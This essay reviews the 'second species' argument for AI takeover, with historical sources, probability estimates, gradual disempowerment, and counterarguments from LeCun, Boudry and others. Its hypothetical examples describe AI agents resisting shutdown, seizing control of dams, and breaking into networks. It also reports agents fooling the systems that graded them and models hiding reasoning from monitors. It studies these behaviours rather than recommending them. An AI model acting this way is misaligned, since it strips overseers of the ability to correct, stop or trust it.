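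The closest precedent for shaping the behaviour of AI is the domestication of animals. Over thousands of years, farmers made cattle tamer by breeding from docile animals and slaughtering dangerous ones. But the farmers had control from the beginning and could correct their mistakes in the next generation. The animals were also less capable than the farmers and could not have hidden their temper in order to breed. So although domestication is good evidence that one species can shape another's behaviour, it is weak evidence that people could do this to something more capable than themselves.

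Displacement without hostility carries over better to AI. The competition equations have no term for motives or for whether a population evolved or was manufactured. If two populations need the same things and one can make more use of them, the other can lose out even if nobody wishes it harm. The aurochs disappeared mostly because people wanted beef and pasture. An AI system whose goals left out human welfare might treat human needs the way people treated those of the aurochs.

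How much AI systems and people would compete is much less clear. Machines have no direct use for crops, but they need electricity, metals and land for buildings. They could also operate where people can't live, such as in deserts or space, which would reduce the overlap. In the model, populations grow through reproduction, whereas at present people decide how many machines to build. The equations would describe the situation properly only if machines controlled their own production, or if competition between companies and countries kept people building more of them whatever the consequences.

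The reasons some animals survived human dominance don't all apply equally well to people under AI. People could remain useful to machines for a time, but that could end, as it largely did for horses. Humans breed slowly and need a lot of space and food, so they would do badly at surviving the way rats do. The remaining reason is concern, which an AI system would not have just because it was intelligent. People's sympathy for gorillas probably comes from feelings that evolved for looking after children and companions. An AI system's designers would have to produce something that did the same job from the start, rather than after the damage was done.

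Extinction, domestication and protection have each happened many times, but always under human dominance, so we can't tell from the record whether any other dominant party would act the same way. The share of species that did well under human rule is therefore not a meaningful estimate of the probability that people would do well under machines.

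## The argument that more intelligent machines would take the human position

Writers compared machines to a rival species long before anyone built an electronic computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He compared the simple lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the time, and observed that machines had developed far faster than any animal or plant. He concluded that people were creating their own successors, and that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

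Butler thought machines would look after people about as well as people look after useful animals, because machines needed people to build, fuel and repair them. He did not expect a war. He expected people to depend on machines more every day, and more people to spend their lives tending them. He ended by calling on his readers to destroy every machine at once, which he probably didn't mean seriously.

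Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, returned to the idea in a 1951 lecture. He argued that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's later novel *Erewhon*. In a BBC radio talk the same year, he said that even if people could keep control by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled. He added that pigs or rats could in theory overtake us too, but that nobody worries about this because their intelligence has hardly changed in all the time we have lived with them.

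In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, described how machines might become more intelligent than people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. In autobiographical notes from 1998, he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

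### The gorilla problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts *Superintelligence* (2014) with the example of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems, that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In a 2015 talk quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, Bostrom asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals didn't flick the off switch on humanity, although they had reasons to. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this.

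Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the comparison its best-known name, the gorilla problem, in *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Mountain gorillas now survive largely because people guard them. Unlike the ancestors of gorillas, who never chose to bring humans into existence, people can choose whether to build superintelligent machines.

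Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, called this the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He starts from the observation that intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He then argues that AI systems will eventually be better than people at the kinds of tasks people use to maintain control. If those systems don't want to obey, humans could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

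Ngo's version of the argument is about the abilities that keep people in control, which presumably include running large organisations and developing new technology. This is more careful than a claim about intelligence in general because, as AI Impacts notes, a calculator is better than anyone at sums but does not dominate people.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) gives the shortest version of the argument in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*. Its one premise is that advanced AI would be like a second species more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is that this is scary. He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but finds it useful when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. One gap he mentions is that people get to build this particular species. If he has time for another sentence, he adds that people would not be able to stop superintelligent AI systems whose goals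 conflicted with human interests.

### The argument in full

AI Impacts, a group that collects arguments and evidence about the future of AI, states the link with human history explicitly, and Ngo breaks the part about AI into four claims. Together they give this argument:

1. Humans dominate other species mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
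3. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
4. Their goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes people don't want.
5. Such systems would gain control of humanity's future.
6. The future would then lose most of its value.

Ngo argues that there is a significant chance of his four claims, numbered 2 to 5 here, all coming true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. The last claim comes from AI Impacts and is a value judgement that some people who expect machines to take over would reject.

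Only the premise about human dominance is about the past. It also supports the claim about control, because if superior ability gave humans control over other animals, it could also give machines control over humans. But the evidence suggests that accumulated knowledge explains more of human dominance than individual reasoning does, which would weaken that support. Ngo also says control depends on factors that had no counterpart when humans spread around the world, such as how far people restrict AI systems and how well they can see what the systems are doing.

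The remaining claims about AI need separate support. Whether people will build far more intelligent systems is an engineering question. Human history provides little evidence about what goals those systems would have or whether they would be misaligned, since no species has ever trained its successor. On goals, Ngo argues from training. Many training environments reward a system for pursuing goals, and he expects some of the resulting goals to be larger in scope than the ones in training. On misalignment, he argues that human desires are complex and that the existing tools for shaping an AI system's goals are inadequate.

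Ngo points out that human success depended on a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as on intelligence. An AI system could in principle be brilliant and lack that drive, so a forecast of what it will do has to account for its motives as well as its abilities.

The argument does not rely heavily on its historical premise. Even if humans had become dominant by pure luck, AI systems that could out-plan any general and break into any computer network would be dangerous if their goals conflicted with ours. Someone can also accept the history of human dominance and still reject the conclusion, for example because they expect AI systems to remain tools with no large-scale goals of their own.

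### How confident its defenders are

Ngo is most confident that people will build much more intelligent systems. He is less confident that misaligned agents would gain control, less still that the systems' goals would be misaligned, and least confident that the systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. He judges each claim assuming that the earlier claims in the argument are true. He worries that his arguments about goals may be too anthropomorphic, though he doesn't see how to reason about generally intelligent systems without some anthropomorphism. Ngo's main doubts are about motives, while the human precedent is mostly evidence about what ability can achieve.

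Carlsmith put numbers on a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). For each step he estimated how likely it was if all the earlier ones held:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own become feasible by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
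| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humans have lost power almost entirely | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. None of the six steps is far-fetched, but each is only moderately likely, so all six together are unlikely. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 percent. His estimate for the first step looks low after the AI progress of the past few years, but raising that estimate alone to 100 percent would only bring the product to about 8 percent. The disagreement therefore now depends more on the later steps. The calculation covers only one way of losing control, so it is not an estimate of the whole risk.

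A probability of this size can still justify a lot of work. Ngo borrows an analogy from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land on Earth sometime in the next century. People might doubt that the message is genuine or that the aliens are hostile, but they should still prepare. Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to risks far below 1 percent. If the probability were really that low, he thinks the arguments would probably contain some basic confusion, which people should clear up first.

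### From ability to power

Greater ability alone doesn't give a machine a reason to seek power. The usual explanation for why it might is instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means, such as resources, influence and continued operation, are useful for very different goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and Bostrom named it in 2012.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using software or machines to carry them out. Suppose that engineers give an agent the goal of making as many correct daily forecasts of a river's level as it can over ten years. If it is right nine days out of ten, it will make about 3,285 correct forecasts.

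Suppose that the operators plan to shut it down after one year, when it will have made about 330 correct forecasts. Perfect accuracy during that year would add at most 37 more. Staying in operation for the other nine years would add nearly 3,000. For its goal alone, avoiding the shutdown is worth about 80 times as much as becoming a perfect forecaster.

More sensors and computing power would also help the agent predict the river. So would control of the dams upstream, because a river is easiest to predict when the forecaster decides how much water to release. Farmers who needed the water at other times would then be an obstacle. The agent could let their fields dry out without disliking them, since its goal doesn't include them.

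Small changes to the goal can alter this result. If the agent's goal were for someone to make correct forecasts, it would have a reason to welcome a better replacement and would object only if the operators were closing the service. An agent that cared only about tomorrow's forecast would gain nothing from preventing a shutdown next year. Engineers could also try to build an agent that ranks its operators' instructions above its forecasting record.

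Instrumental convergence therefore shows that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but not that a trained AI system will have such goals. The danger in the example comes from a ten-year goal with no limits on how the agent pursues it. So the argument depends heavily on whether AI systems will have large-scale goals, which is the claim Ngo is least sure of.

### Takeover against human resistance

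In the more familiar version of the danger, AI systems gain control even though people try to stop them. Such a takeover is easiest to stop while people can still retrain the systems or switch them off. A system whose goals conflicted with people's would therefore do best to behave well during that period, at least when it might be observed, and try to take control only once people were unlikely to be able to stop it. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of safety if the system can tell that it is being tested.

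Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks software can have considerable power without a body. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and that agents will be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure. He also expects some agents to pursue objectives of their own and to get people's cooperation by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them.

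Several AI systems could take over gradually, perhaps while competing with one another, without any one of them suddenly becoming far more capable than everything else. Carlsmith says his report puts less emphasis than some others on very rapid jumps in capability and on scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world. But any takeover would require systems that have goals in conflict with human goals and can overcome human opposition, so it depends on all four of Ngo's claims.

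### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a fight. In 2020, Ngo cited Paul Christiano's scenario of this, called "going out with a whimper", but gave such arguments little weight because no one had yet explored them thoroughly enough. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to explore them.

The argument starts with why economies, cultures and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people control them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems can't run without people. A company needs workers, an army needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a government needs taxpayers, so each has to keep enough people reasonably satisfied. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, that second source of influence disappears, and the deliberate controls weaken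 too.

A government that gets most of its revenue by taxing wages has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to work. If it came to rely on taxes from a few AI companies instead, it would lose much less revenue by neglecting its citizens. They could still vote, but strikes would have little effect, and officials might depend on AI systems for most of what they knew about the country. Kulveit and colleagues expect changes like these to reinforce one another, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn affect the economy.

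This can happen even if every decision is reasonable. A bank lets software approve small loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff do. Competitors follow, and the software starts approving large loans too. After ten years nobody at the bank knows how to judge a loan, so the managers can still formally overrule the software but have no basis for doing so. The same thing could happen at the regulator that oversees the bank.

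80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that people could lose power this way even if developers prevented AI systems from scheming against them. The gradual route therefore doesn't require AI agents with large-scale goals of their own, just as tractors displaced horses without having any goals. Companies and governments supply the goals and use AI systems to pursue them more effectively with fewer people.

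But anyone making this version of the argument has to show that people could not recover their influence later. People constantly delegate decisions, which is harmless as long as they can take those decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. By that definition, they could be numerous and rich and still be disempowered.

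There would probably be an intermediate stage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with autonomous AI agents. During that stage, humanity would still have influence, but people without good AI assistance might have much less than others.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that these scenarios leave out human resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that worsens the problem but none that would slow it. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and change laws. They also react to predictions, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its collapse by withdrawing their money. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door,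 which people can decide not to walk through. Jedlička thinks serious social conflict is likely before or during the spread of advanced AI, and could reverse the trend or send it in an unexpected direction.

Jedlička is right that a smooth decline without opposition is unlikely. But strikes, boycotts, votes and refusals to serve all work because other people depend on those who take part, and AI would reduce that dependence. Early resistance could work well, but the same resistance twenty years later might achieve nothing. International competition makes early resistance harder, because a country that restricts AI on its own may fall behind one that doesn't.

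The gradual version is also closer to Butler's original letter than the takeover version is. He expected people to lose their position by depending on machines, and to be comfortable while it happened.

### Restating the argument for populations of machines

AI Impacts lists the objection that the second species argument misidentifies the cause of human dominance. On this view, humans plausibly dominate because they communicate and store information through culture, rather than because of what any individual can work out. Great intelligence alone would then not make a machine dominant, just as it would not be enough for a person alone in the Arctic to survive.

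The evidence about human history mostly supports this objection, but the argument still holds with some changes. A population of AI systems that could build up shared knowledge as humans did, only faster or better, could gain control for the same reason humans did. Turing had already suggested this when he imagined machines sharpening their wits by talking to each other.

Copying makes such a population easy to produce. Ngo told Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* that training a model is expensive but running another copy is cheap. He thinks people underrate the importance of cultural evolution in human history, and he expects interactions among many AI systems to matter for the same reason. He also offered a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers think 1,000 times faster, with their computers sped up by the same factor. They would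 have the equivalent of 1,000 years to work in one calendar year.

Ngo acknowledges that these scientists would find it harder to deal with the outside world. A three-month drug trial would still take three months, which would feel to them like 250 years. They could therefore make enormous progress in mathematics or software but much less in fields that depend on slow physical experiments.

The restated argument no longer depends on a machine vastly more intelligent than any person. Greater numbers and better know-how could be enough, as with modern humans and Neanderthals. AI systems about as capable as skilled people might gain a decisive advantage if there were enough of them and they shared what they learned, starting from what humans have already written down.

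The restatement needs more evidence about how AI systems learn from one another. The systems would have to produce improvements themselves, pass them on and keep finding new ones over many rounds. Picking up skills that people supply, as bees and chimpanzees have done in experiments, would not be enough. The systems would also have to differ from one another, like the learners in Henrich's model.

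The argument also requires a reason why people could not keep up by learning from the machines. The machines' discoveries might come too fast, be kept secret, or take forms that people can't use.

Ngo doesn't think people would be much safer if a large population of AI systems had many conflicting goals, though some find this prospect reassuring because the systems might keep one another in check. Copies of one system will either all be aligned or all be misaligned. The systems also wouldn't need a common plan to displace humans, since humans displaced other species all over the world while fighting one another most of the time. But divisions among AI systems could still matter if people could use some of them to restrain the others.

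### What AI developers said in 2026

In 2026 some of the people building these systems spoke openly about losing control of them. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki writes that the intelligence of current AI models isn't directly comparable to human intelligence, and that AI doesn't need to match every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous; it "just needs to surpass enough of them". He also expects progress to continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development, as Good predicted.

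Pachocki bases his case on how developers make AI models and what they can't yet control, not on what humans did to gorillas or Neanderthals. Developers repeat a simple optimisation step many times using an enormous amount of computing power, and the resulting model is too complex for anyone to understand fully. He therefore thinks nobody can assume such a model will follow human principles by default.

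He separates goal alignment, which is whether an AI system tries to do what someone asked, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to good principles in unfamiliar situations or when its instructions are unclear. He worries mainly about value alignment. As AI systems become more capable, they encounter situations less and less like those in training, and developers can't be sure how they will act.

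Pachocki says that the two main training methods both have weaknesses. In one, developers reward a model for behaviour that fits written rules or preferences, usually as judged by another AI system. This works well on average but can fail in situations that the training didn't cover. His example is an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside the scope of their task and against the spirit of their training.

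The other method adds examples of good behaviour to the text a model learns from, but later training on very hard objectives can undo the benefit. The model may still produce reasoning that sounds principled but use it to justify whatever achieves the objective.

OpenAI has mainly checked for such problems by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it out.

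These observations provide the evidence that the second species argument most needs, because we can infer little about the goals of machines from human history. They don't prove that future systems will try to take control. Pachocki also says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that alignment may not improve fast enough to keep up with intelligence. As an OpenAI executive, he has commercial reasons to describe its models as powerful, but much less to gain from saying that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

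Pachocki is concerned about both ways of losing control. He warns about agents with their own objectives and wants to preserve human agency in a world where AI could do most tasks. He also warns that a few people with a large computer could do what once took thousands of experts. The species comparison tends to hide this danger because some humans would keep control while most lost it.

Other people in the industry have made similar statements. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, used the species comparison years earlier in an essay that AI Impacts quotes, writing that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict and that a merger between people and machines is probably the best case. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving the industry because he feared labs were racing to build self-improving systems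 that nobody could control. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes Coxon's estimate that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

OpenAI already hands much of its own work to AI agents. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), on the day Pachocki's essay appeared, the company reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If the two kinds of workday are comparable, agents did about three quarters of the work. The figure measures the amount of work rather than who made the decisions, so it doesn't show that people at OpenAI have lost control of their research.

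Pachocki would like shared safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until such standards exist. He thinks the best reason to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI, but he doesn't think greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice, especially in the short term. OpenAI still directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Such competition could keep people handing over work to AI even when many would prefer to slow down.

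## The argument that intelligence does not bring dominance

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as people in every domain, but he expects people to stay in charge of them. He thinks the second species argument is wrong to infer control from intelligence. Many other critics reject that inference too, though for different reasons.

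### The drive to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the best-known version of this objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and argue that intelligence doesn't supply the goal. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which favoured those that survived and reproduced. Our primate ancestors also competed for rank, and intelligence helped them win. AI systems have no such history, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for them to have a survival instinct or a wish to rule.

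Some intelligent animals show little interest in dominance. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species do fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

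In a 2023 social media post reported by The Decoder, LeCun wrote that humans would remain the "apex species" because they would still set the agenda. Politicians and executives often employ people cleverer than themselves, and most of those employees don't want the boss's job. He thinks engineers can build AI to be like those employees. He still held this view in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he compared future AI systems to a staff of research assistants who might be better than scientists at solving individual problems but would still take direction from them.

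The animal examples are good evidence that intelligence and ambition can exist separately. The comparison with staff is weaker, because more than a lack of ambition stops employees from taking over. A minister's adviser needs a salary, can't make copies of herself, and would go to prison for forging the minister's signature. When such restraints weaken, staff sometimes take over. The Merovingian kings of the Franks let officials called mayors of the palace run their kingdom, and in 751 one mayor, Pepin the Short, deposed the king and took the throne.

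Stuart Russell, who named the gorilla problem, replied to LeCun that a machine doesn't need ambition to be dangerous, because power is useful for almost any goal. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes his example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. If the chance of being switched off is 1 percent, pressing the button raises the chance of success from 99 to 100 percent. The best plan for fetching coffee therefore includes pressing it, even though the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

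LeCun proposes AI systems that pursue set objectives within guardrails, and compares the remaining risk to that of aeroplanes, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. A guardrail that stops Russell's robot from pressing the button is easy to write. If a cup of coffee is worth one point, pressing the button gains the robot 0.01 points on average, so a penalty of 0.02 points would stop it. But the robot could also lock the door, hide the switch or talk the person out of using it. Its designers would have to anticipate each of these actions or find a general rule that covered them all, and a more capable robot would find more ways around an incomplete list.

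A better defence of LeCun is that useful systems may not have goals like the robot's. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes two meanings of "goal": the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every situation and are tied to self-preservation, and the narrow targets of software, which depend on the context. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* similarly questions whether markets reward the kind of goal-directedness that would make a system seek control of everything. For example, a company that wants its accounts finished by Friday would not want an agent that would do anything to finish them.

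This is plausible for short tasks. It is less reassuring when a company wants an agent to work for months and overcome whatever obstacles it meets, because those obstacles might include people who could interrupt the work.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Zador and LeCun rely on the fact that AI never went through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that it will. Natural selection doesn't require genes or even living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, and Hendrycks thinks AI development meets all of them:

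- **Variation.** Individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users want AI for different jobs and adapt it in different ways.
- **Heredity.** Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse designs, data and code, and they imitate successful rivals.
- **Differences in fitness.** Some variants spread more than others. Customers abandon some systems, while developers copy and extend the ones that sell.

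Hendrycks worries that undesirable traits would spread among AI agents without anyone intending it. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent has more options, so it will win some business that the law-abiding one loses. Similarly, an agent that is deeply embedded in a company's daily work is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to be running a year later.

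He expects that after many rounds, the most influential AI systems will be deceptive, power-seeking and good at staying in operation. He calls such systems selfish because they spread at the expense of people, whether or not they have feelings or intentions. The process could be fast, since developers can replace software in days, while a human generation takes decades. A careful company could not stop it alone, because less careful competitors would take its customers.

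### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks relies on this broad definition to show that AI will evolve, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind.

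They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, parents pass on small, undirected changes to their offspring. AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow from competitors, so AI systems don't form neat family trees. Above all, people choose which systems to train, release and retire. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI is domesticated.

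*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that because developers select AI systems for being useful and pleasing, the more likely problem is a chatbot that flatters its users and confirms their unrealistic beliefs.

Domestication does not guarantee safety. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. A market also has no single breeder, so competition could produce systems that no company wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition made flying safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished airlines for failures. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious lapses in Pan Am's security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

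The aviation example works because everyone can see a plane crash. An AI company's customers may not notice when an agent misreports its work, and the harm may fall on someone else. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can fail in far more ways than an aeroplane and that its makers understand it less well. They reply that breeders knew nothing about genes and still produced tame animals, although they occasionally produced poisonous crops too.

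*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each system gets. If two systems are equally capable but one scores higher by making its work look better than it is, people give that one more computing power, so it has more descendants. Harris shows that selection then favours both capability and deception, provided that reproductive success has a ceiling and every system has some chance of producing successors just like itself. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests rather than human judgement. This is easier for software that either runs or crashes than for medical or political advice.

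Boudry and Friederich consider a version of this problem in which a system hides its selfishness from the people selecting it. They object that the scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. In Harris's model, however, deception spreads without prior selfishness, simply because it is advantageous.

### When helping people is an advantage

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to study when natural selection would produce this kindness. They find that dependence isn't enough. If helpful AI systems make people richer, and people then support all AI systems equally, the unhelpful ones get the same support without giving up anything to help.

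An AI system can benefit from helping people if they direct their support to the systems that help. Copies of one AI model share software and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop them all, and people can choose which ones to restore. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in nine rounds out of ten each helpful copy leaves two copies and each unhelpful one leaves three, because it puts no resources into helping. In the other round, a fault stops every copy and people restart only the helpful ones.

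A family of systems with no helpful members dies out at the first fault. If all its members are helpful, it grows in the long run by a factor of about 1.87 per round. It grows fastest, by a factor of about 2.17, when 30 percent are helpful. Selection therefore favours some helpfulness, even though helpful copies multiply more slowly in every normal round.

If at least a quarter of the unhelpful copies can restart themselves after a fault, the best share of helpful copies falls to zero. The same happens if people restart a quarter of the unhelpful copies by mistake. In their full model, Lo and Zhao also find a threshold for how independent AI systems can become and another for how accurately people must identify the helpful ones.

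People may also stop checking AI systems, because checking takes time and money while everyone benefits from the results, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. Stronger penalties don't necessarily help, because they can favour systems that only appear to comply if the checks are unreliable. There are already signs of this problem. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

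Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. So they disagree with him mostly about whether people will keep control of how AI systems reproduce. They note that GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by itself. AI agents have since taken over much of the work of developing new models, although people still decide which ones to release.

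Boudry and Friederich add that AI systems in charge of their own development would plan it, so selection still wouldn't be blind. But dogs became tame because their breeders wanted tame dogs. AI systems that chose the traits of their successors could plan carefully and still not choose the traits people want.

### What "more intelligent" means

The essayist Mike Brock (2026) thinks the comparison with gorillas persuades people too easily. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, he complains that listeners get a picture of helplessness without learning which AI abilities would make them helpless. People slide from "better at a task" to "generally smarter", and then to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing", though each of these claims needs its own evidence.

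Brock points out that experts define intelligence differently. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, while Nick Bostrom defines it roughly as the capacity to find means to an end. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by performance at most economically valuable work. A program that excelled at selling people things they don't need might do well commercially, but that wouldn't show that it learned efficiently or understood what it was doing.

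In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no single scale can rank all intelligent beings. Suppose an AI system scores 90 at programming and 30 at household repairs, while a person scores 50 and 80. If programming counts double, the system has the higher average, 70 to 60. If repairs count double, the person does, 70 to 50. Neither weighting is obviously right, and real minds differ in far more than two ways.

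Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Neither a silly mistake nor a high score on an IQ test therefore shows how capable a system is overall.

The second species argument doesn't need an overall ranking, since Richard Ngo's version is only about the abilities that keep people in control. An AI system that couldn't fix a tap might still be able to take control of a computer network, a company or an army. But anyone who makes this argument has to say which abilities matter.

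AI Impacts offers a counterexample to the claim that the more intelligent of two species will always control the other. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them. The example is weaker evidence about people and AI, because elephants and moths need different things, and an elephant would gain nothing from controlling moths. Elephants also lack the cumulative culture that explains much of human dominance.

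A defender of the second species argument should therefore specify four things: the ability in question, the power it would bring, why the system would use that power against people's wishes, and why people couldn't stop it. Suppose an AI system can break into banks' computers faster than their staff can repair them. It could steal money and use it to buy computing power and human help. The system would have a reason to do this only if it served its goal or if somebody told it to. The banks could disconnect their computers, so the defender must also explain why they wouldn't, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the theft or because too many businesses depended on the network. Each of these claims is much easier to investigate than the claim that AI will be "smarter than us".

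Brock also thinks intelligence can't be fully understood apart from conscious involvement in the world. He rightly points out that a machine that resists interruption doesn't necessarily fear death, but Russell's robot would press the button without any fear. Consciousness matters a great deal for what people owe machines but much less for whether machines could take control.

### Capability and power

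In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from its power to change the world. They attribute the growth of human power to knowledge and technology rather than better brains, and they expect that growth to continue, with AI as one more technology that people use.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Both transformed society, but over decades, because companies, laws and habits change slowly. The paper predicts that more and more human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. This wouldn't require AI systems to have perfect goals, because operators can limit a system's access to what its task requires, monitor its actions and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other dangerous machinery.

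Capability and power are different, since a brilliant chess program that can only send moves to an opponent has almost no power. But if people became powerful through technology rather than better brains, an AI system might do the same. It would only need to operate the technology, much of which already runs on computers. Limits on a system's access also work only while it can't get around them, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI expects agents to be able to break into all but the most secure infrastructure.

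Owners have reasons to remove the limits themselves, since an agent that can pay a company's bills is more useful than one that can only read them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be worth using. That should discourage companies from using systems that fail often and visibly. Companies would be less protected from a system that worked well for two years, because its owners might have stopped checking it by then.

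### Tools and tool users

The physicist Anthony Aguirre agrees that AI can remain a tool, but only if people decide not to build certain systems. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A Go program can be superhuman, but only at one game; a chatbot can discuss almost anything, but responds only when prompted; and a self-driving car acts by itself, but can only drive. Humans have all three properties, and Aguirre argues that machines with all three could replace people entirely. If such machines were superhuman, he would call them a second species rather than a tool.

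Aguirre proposes that governments track the computing power used to train and run AI, and limit it through laws and security features in the chips. Developers whose systems combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while those making more limited tools would face lighter rules. He thinks governments could enforce this because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI much as they have kept control of other technologies, but Aguirre expects competition between companies and countries to produce the dangerous combination unless governments prevent it.

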